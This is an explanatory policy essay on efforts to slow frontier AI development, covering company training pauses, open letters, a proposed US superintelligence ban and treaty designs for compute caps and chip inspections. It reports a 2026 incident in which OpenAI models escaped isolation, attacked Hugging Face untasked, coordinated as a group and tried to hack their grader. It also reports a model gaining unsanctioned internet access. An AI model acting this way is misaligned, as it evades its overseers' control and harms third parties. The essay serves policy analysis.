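A company that delays a release can keep training its next model. People who worry about development itself have therefore asked companies to slow their research and training. No company did so when thousands of people asked in 2023, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back part of their work.

### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.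 The signatories included AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

No laboratory paused in response to the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and it announced its first chatbot in November.

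The pause would have held OpenAI back the most, because only OpenAI had released a model as strong as GPT-4 and its rivals would have had time to catch up. The signatories also wanted the pause to be verifiable, but nobody had a working way to check what a company was training. A developer that stopped would have had to trust that its rivals had stopped too.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. He considered stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable because if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. The one way he saw to gain a little time was to deny those countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.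 In June he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable", and gave Claude Mythos Preview as the main example.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He fears that, if left unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself, supports his account of the speed-up, but it covers only one company.

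Amodei's second reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test how well they could hack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Amodei adds that the agents acted as a devoted group, with some sacrificing themselves for its success, and that they tried to hack the program that graded them.

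Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries about what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing at an accelerating rate and that alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend, does not catch up.

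### Three steps towards a slower pace

The first step in Amodei's plan is for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators could tell each company whether the others were keeping a promise to slow down, though they would not slow development by themselves.

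The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Some agreements would need government support, since competitors that jointly hold back their products may break antitrust law. The third step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei does not think he should have supported the pause proposed in 2023, which he says "made little sense". Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent it on alignment.

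This is a good argument about alignment research, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to train inspectors, pass laws or work out how to monitor large training runs, none of which required a better model. By 2026 they still lacked the tools to slow the whole industry, and in July Amodei himself signed a letter asking for them.

His plan also has a timing problem. He warned in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He has since estimated that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Democracies coordinating among themselves could therefore slow down by at most about a year, and perhaps only six months, but he wants a year or two. Any further slowdown would require an agreement with China or measures that slow China down.

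### Who agreed to slow down

The letter that Amodei signed in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually had 1,171 signatories who worked at frontier AI companies. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief science officer, who is also a co-founder. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to slow automated AI research across the industry. They wanted the ability to slow down later, though news coverage such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made this sound like a demand to slow down immediately.

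The letter's signatories explained that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Because the signatories build the models, their letter is good evidence that many insiders see the race as a trap, but it doesn't show that they would accept a particular limit on their own employer.

By September the pressure on the companies had grown. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". At a staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

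Amodei's essay appeared a few days later, and the heads of his main rivals responded within nine hours. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published at 10 a.m., and an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but wrote that the details needed more work. Altman also promised to let in outside evaluators and said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

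Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, although his company's chief AI scientist had signed the employees' letter. Supporters of a slowdown made different promises. Altman said progress would stay rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026), a standard that a company could meet with a one-day delay. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but still called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

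### What the companies did

OpenAI had begun to slow down before Amodei's essay. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

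OpenAI spent the two-week pause securing its research systems and expanding its monitoring. It estimated that monitoring its models takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use when they run, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Because this extra demand is ongoing, it may slow a company more than a two-week pause does.

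The second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October and now runs frontier training without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Anthropic took its main steps in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will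 wait 14 days before using that model for research into more capable ones.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Work on less capable models |
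| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until misuse filters improve | Research inside the company |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days per model, as an experiment | Research with older models |

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed a specific failure or warning sign. Anthropic's delay is more unusual because, according to Amodei, it was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone the training run further if it needed to. This is evidence against the claim that a company in a race will never slow down unless forced to. But each company kept working on AI during its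 delays, and neither gave up a model it had planned to build.

### How much a six-week delay changes

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that the training delay will matter much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

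The estimate is low because Anthropic is delaying a training run while its research continues. In the group's model, AI capability depends on the computing power used for training and on how efficiently the software uses it. Research makes the software more efficient, and the speed of research depends on staff, computing power for experiments and help from existing AI. If a company postpones pretraining, its researchers can keep finding better methods and use them when the run starts. They mainly lose the help the new model would have given them during the weeks of delay.

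Going without a new model for six weeks can set research back by only a few days. If the model would have made research 6% faster, waiting 42 days to use it would lose 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. The 6% is only an illustration, and the loss would be larger if the new model were a much better researcher than the old one.

The 14-day wait should matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. Each model helps to build the next, so the wait lengthens every round of AI research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later and TED-AI about four weeks later. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five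 months. Lifland's estimates are all medians of wide ranges.

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay could use up half of that lead. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate of how much later dangerous AI will arrive, because a delay can take away much of one company's lead and still barely change when the technology appears, especially if its rivals carry on.

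The delay could also reduce the danger without changing that date. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that is a benefit that Lifland's figure of two to three days doesn't include. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has done this.

Even a complete six-week halt would offset only a fraction of the acceleration that Amodei describes. A company working at twice its old speed makes two years' worth of its old progress in one year. If it stopped all work for six weeks of that year, it would still make almost 1.8 years' worth.

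### Critics who want a longer stop

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long it takes to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress.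 Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so neither has much direct evidence, but Lifland's plan would do better if the problem is harder than expected.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate", so getting rivals to copy them does not justify speeding up the field. Some copying has happened, however. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessments by four outside organisations, which had begun by mid-November.

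In a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but every developer can apply it to itself, and they can't all be the safest. It also doesn't count against a joint slowdown, which might improve everyone's chances.

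### Critics who suspect self-interest

On the evening Amodei's first essay was published, David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call was "another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means shaping the rules to suit oneself, for instance by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it didn't choose.

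Joint pacing could also suit whichever company is ahead, since it gives rivals less opportunity to overtake. Amodei himself presents it as a way to do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, finds much of the worry reasonable but "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest". The same person can be both worried and self-interested, and a selfish motive does not make the danger any smaller.

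It is harder to tell from outside whether the pauses set the companies back. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Some Chinese commentators suspected that the August pause was marketing, or that other laboratories would learn to blame safety when a training run disappointed them. Another commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could answer the question if they saw the original schedule and could publish what they found.

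The companies partly met Sacks's challenge. OpenAI paused again eight days after he made it, though in response to a fault, and Anthropic delayed its training run although no law required it. These actions count somewhat against his suspicion, but a company trying to influence lawmakers might also accept a short delay to make its case more convincing.

### Critics who think any slowdown is a mistake

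Sacks's other objection is that slowing down lets adversaries without such scruples catch up. This is a serious argument against a long halt in one country, but a much weaker one against what the companies have done so far, since six weeks is less than a quarter of even a six-month lead. Stopping Chinese developers from stealing model weights, one purpose of Anthropic's delay, could also protect the lead better than six weeks of extra training.

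Zuckerberg is more optimistic about AI than Amodei, and some technology leaders resent the suggestion that their companies can't ensure safety on their own. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against leaving safety entirely to each company, because OpenAI was running the test itself and still failed to contain its models. It is less useful for deciding how much companies should slow down, since better isolation might have prevented the attack without delaying development much.

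Slowing down could also delay medical cures, which matters to Amodei personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying those cures by a year would lead to a great many deaths. The two to three days that Lifland expects from the training delay would lead to far fewer, but would also leave little extra time to prevent a catastrophe.

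## Laws and agreements to stop superintelligence

AI companies have so far delayed parts of their work by weeks. People who want a delay of years, or no superintelligence at all, have turned to governments, which can pass laws that apply to every company in a country and make agreements with other countries.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, but the Statement sets no time limit, so the ban would be permanent if scientists never agreed.

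Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The Statement doesn't say how to tell whether either condition for lifting the ban has been met. A government that turned it into law would have to decide which scientists count, how many of them must agree and how to measure public support. This vagueness probably made it easier for people as different as Hinton and Bannon to sign.

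The organisers' own polling found that 64% of people agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo, as Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Almost a third chose neither. The Statement doesn't mention a ban's drawbacks or what China might do, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with it. The poll is good evidence that few people want companies to carry on as they are, but weaker evidence that voters would keep supporting a ban that lowered the value of their pensions or delayed a medicine.

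### A bill to ban it in the United States

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In March he had introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws on AI's dangers.

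The new bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The second is AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

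The first definition is much broader than the usual one, under which superintelligence far outperforms people at nearly everything. Some models already on sale might match people across a broad range of tasks. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill, which its sponsors unveiled on 23 September, as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability. That description is narrower, but regulators would still have to decide which humans to compare a system with, and at how many tasks.

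The second definition fits the danger better but is harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity. The sponsors therefore also want to ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions and help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. AI models can already deceive people and help to build their successors, so a strict reading could ban much of what companies sell today, while a lenient one might ban nothing until it was too late.

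The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing advanced AI and get final approval before releasing it publicly. The bill would cover training as well as release, unlike the government's interventions of June 2026. The department would also monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

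Sanders and Casar accept that a ban in one country would not be enough. Their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and to use export controls to keep others from building it. Some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause before such an agreement exists. Casar replied that letting companies set rules according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address the worry that Chinese developers would overtake American ones during the pause.

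Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled it. ABC News thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree even on much weaker rules. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

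### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump opposes controls of this kind. At the United Nations on 22 September, he repeated his objection to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and told delegates that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also said that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a week later. Under it, companies volunteer for four layers of controls and audits. The accord concerns how carefully they build superintelligence and does not meet Sanders and Casar's demand that they not build it.

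Beijing also rejected a slowdown in September. Each government can point to the other as a reason to continue, although it is unclear whether either would stop if the other did. Carlsmith argues that such rivals may face a trust dilemma, in which each should hold back as long as the other does. But a leader who thinks the danger is close to zero would go ahead even if the rival held back, and Trump's remark fits that view better than it fits a trust dilemma.

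China and the United States have at least begun to talk about AI. Their teams discussed it during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington but reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House did announce a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next high-level exchange due by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

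On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The talks had not taken place a week later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

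A channel for warnings could keep governments from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, and it would give officials some practice in telling each other unwelcome facts, but it does not slow AI development. Arms control has often begun with small steps like this. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants the next step to be an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

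### What a ban would limit

Advocates of a ban have proposed fairly detailed agreements for governments to sign. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons to propose a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present the most complete design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, and want to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

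They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so they limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The table shows their limits and how long training would take on 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
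| 10^22 to 10^24 | Prior approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| More than 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |

The upper limit is deliberately below what developers were already using. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The agreement would also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

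Limits on computing power alone would not work for long, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. For this reason, Scher and colleagues, who admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips.

### How inspectors would count and watch chips

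Within 120 days, each country would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Large data centres would not have to move or change owners. Governments would list their chips in a register, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

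Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 or more H100s by their size and electricity use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would need sales records, police investigations and informants to find these.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. China's own chip industry is an exception, and it will matter more as it grows. Taiwan's disputed status is another complication, though Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

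Inspectors would then have to check that nobody was using the chips for banned training. They could install cameras, measure power use and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so if inspectors allowed only slow cables between the chips, a data centre could keep serving customers but could hardly train a large model. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

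This plan is already becoming outdated. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research, so they focused on training and left the everyday use of models mostly alone. They warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, inspectors would also have to monitor what people used it for, which is more invasive and might be impossible. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research suggests that AI has reached that point or is close to it. A ban signed in 2027 would therefore have to be stricter than the one they designed, or it would carry more risk.

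### What happens to a country that refuses

According to Scher and colleagues, an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want every country to join the pause. Member countries could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while other countries would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them.

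If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy, trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the agreement would let them sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. An attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and stop once the threat was gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A member leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, by contrast, would have the United States resume development if China refused to slow down.

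Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in about 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China and the United States could, so a threat to bomb either country's data centres would be much less believable and far more dangerous. North Korea is also a discouraging precedent, since it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions.

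The agreement depends especially on the two countries that would be hardest to punish. Any surprise inspection would need the consensus of a council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so each could block inspections of its own sites. The Soviet Union had a similar veto over complaints about biological weapons. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own intelligence effort, and a refusal to admit inspectors would itself be a warning. They also mention a more drastic option, in which each side installs a switch that can permanently disable the other's chips. That would make cheating riskier without requiring a war, but generals on both sides would strongly oppose it.

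### Research that inspectors cannot see

In March 2026 Carlsmith argued that restraint is worth a serious effort but faces several obstacles. The first is that research on algorithms is hard to monitor. The United States might be confident that China was building no new data centres and still not know whether a secret team was finding better ways to train AI.

Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the leading developers stop completely and a hidden project with 10% of their computing power keeps up this rate, it needs a tenfold improvement, or about 3.3 halvings, to catch up. The table extends the calculation to other cases.

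| Hidden project's share of the leaders' computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

Each tenfold cut in the hidden computing power adds about 2.2 years at the middle rate. Thorough inspections can therefore gain years, but not decades, unless they also slow the research. More efficient algorithms also weaken the limit on the small groups of chips that the draft agreement allows. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes two years to train on 16 H100s today would take less than three months to train two years from now, and about nine days four years from now.

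A ban would probably slow algorithmic research, since researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas, and most would not work on something illegal. Governments already forbid some chemical and biological research with fair success. However, AI could speed up algorithmic research by doing it for a hidden project, if the project has enough chips to run the AI.

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring researchers as well as chips. They count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and think the most important number only in the hundreds. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations, while governments could offer asylum to informants. They concede that this might miss a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers. Carlsmith worries that surveillance thorough enough to rule out every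 secret project would itself be frightening.

He thinks a large coalition could still be reasonably confident that nobody would build and deploy world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. It could tighten the limits on computing power each year to account for better algorithms. These early years would also be the most valuable for safety research, because researchers could solve the easier problems first. Scher and colleagues agree that even five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to count on that being enough. The table supports Carlsmith's doubts about a ban lasting decades, but it offers little support for the claim that a ban would fail at once.

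### Starting again

Stopping everyone is simpler than deciding who may continue and when, but national regulators already make similar decisions in other industries. A drug company, for example, shows its evidence to a regulator that doesn't make drugs and keeps the company's secrets from competitors. Carlsmith thinks AI companies could submit safety cases to a national regulator in much the same way.

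No regulator is neutral between the United States and China. If an American laboratory had to show an international body exactly how its next model worked, the US government would assume that China would soon know too. Leaked methods could help any secret Chinese project, so each approval would weaken the ban. The draft agreement largely avoids this problem while the ban lasts. American and Chinese inspectors would see the code and data for medium-sized training runs, but those runs could use only methods already on an approved list. The problem would return once someone asked for permission to use a new method.

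Carlsmith considers three ways around this problem. Countries could share their methods openly, though the leader would lose much of its advantage. AI tools might one day check a safety case without revealing its details to anyone. Or governments could halt first and settle the rest later, which he accepts may be worthwhile if the danger is extreme. But if the halt can last only a few years, they would have to settle the rest soon. He would rather have standards that apply at each new level of capability than one long pause followed by an unrestricted race.

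The right time to restart also depends on the other risks people face while they wait. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year of safety work is clearly worthwhile when it lowers the risk from AI from 20% to 15%. When it lowers that risk from 1% to 0.8%, waiting is still worthwhile for humanity's long-term survival, but not for people who care only about living longer themselves. Bostrom, who considers only people alive now, concludes that a delay of more than a few years would usually not be worthwhile.

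This counts against waiting for anything close to proof or universal agreement, which a strict reading of the Statement's first condition might require. It also counts against a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. A supporter of the bill could answer that extinction is irreversible, while a later Congress could repeal the ban.

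### Who would hold the power

An authority powerful enough to stop superintelligence everywhere could abuse that power. Carlsmith worries most about plans that merge all advanced AI into one project, or that rely on one country's military dominance to enforce the rules. The draft agreement doesn't create a single project, and companies could keep their chips. But the United States and China would control the budget, the inspections and any changes to the agreement, and they would set limits on research that every other country would have to accept.

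Scher and colleagues reply that having no ban would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it. Carlsmith agrees that uncontrolled development also concentrates power, and suggests dividing oversight among several bodies, publishing what they do and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date would limit abuse, but a country that wanted to race to build superintelligence could prepare for that date.

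He also thinks that people worried about AI safety have been too slow to admit that restraint could help authoritarian governments. If democracies regulate their companies and China doesn't, the democracies may lose their lead. Even a joint halt could end that lead if it gave China time to build up its chip industry or if inspections revealed American methods. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

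A halt that froze every country's AI development at its current level would, in principle, preserve the United States' lead. China would have to accept staying behind, which it might do if it feared losing the race more than it disliked second place. The United States would have to accept Chinese inspectors in its data centres. Neither government has offered these concessions, and a president who believes that the first country to build superintelligence wins has little reason to offer them first.

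## What decides whether a dangerous technology gets built

The United States and China have little reason to make concessions while each hopes to gain a great deal by building dangerous AI. The size of that gain is one of seven conditions that may explain why people built some dangerous technologies and refused to build others. Each entry in the table is a judgement about a whole case, so it doesn't show differences between countries or decades.

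| | Atomic bomb | Biological weapons | Human cloning | Embryo editing | Mirror bacteria | Dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's advantage | Huge, within a few years | Doubtful | Small and slow | Small so far | Small | Possibly huge and quick |
| Substitutes | None at first, later an ally's bomb | Nuclear weapons, for a few countries | Other fertility treatments | Embryo testing | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Narrow AI, for some jobs |
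| Able builders and cost | A few governments, at great cost | Most industrial countries, fairly cheaply | A few skilled teams | Small teams, cheaply | Nobody yet, large investment needed | A few companies, at great cost for now |
| Can others detect cheating? | Often, from plants and tests | Rarely | Hardly, before a birth | Hardly, before a birth | Partly, through funders and suppliers | Large data centres yes, algorithms hardly |
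| Danger to the builder | Through retaliation | Some, from epidemics | None | None | Yes | Yes, if the builder loses control |
| Danger clear beforehand? | Yes | Largely | Yes, from animals | Largely | Fairly, from theory | Disputed |
| Can a first lapse be undone? | Mostly, by dismantling the weapon | Usually, unless the disease spreads | Harm stays with a few people | Few people harmed, but descendants inherit changes | Probably not | Perhaps not |
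| What happened | Nine countries have it | Most countries refrained, some built it secretly | No known case | One scientist did it | Biologists dropped their plans | Undecided |

### Which conditions go with restraint

The size of the advantage a builder could expect best matches which dangerous technologies were built. Governments expected a huge advantage from the atomic bomb and built it, while most people refrained from building technologies that offered little advantage. The availability of substitutes matches the outcomes almost as well, but this is hardly separate evidence, because a good substitute reduces the advantage of building the dangerous technology.

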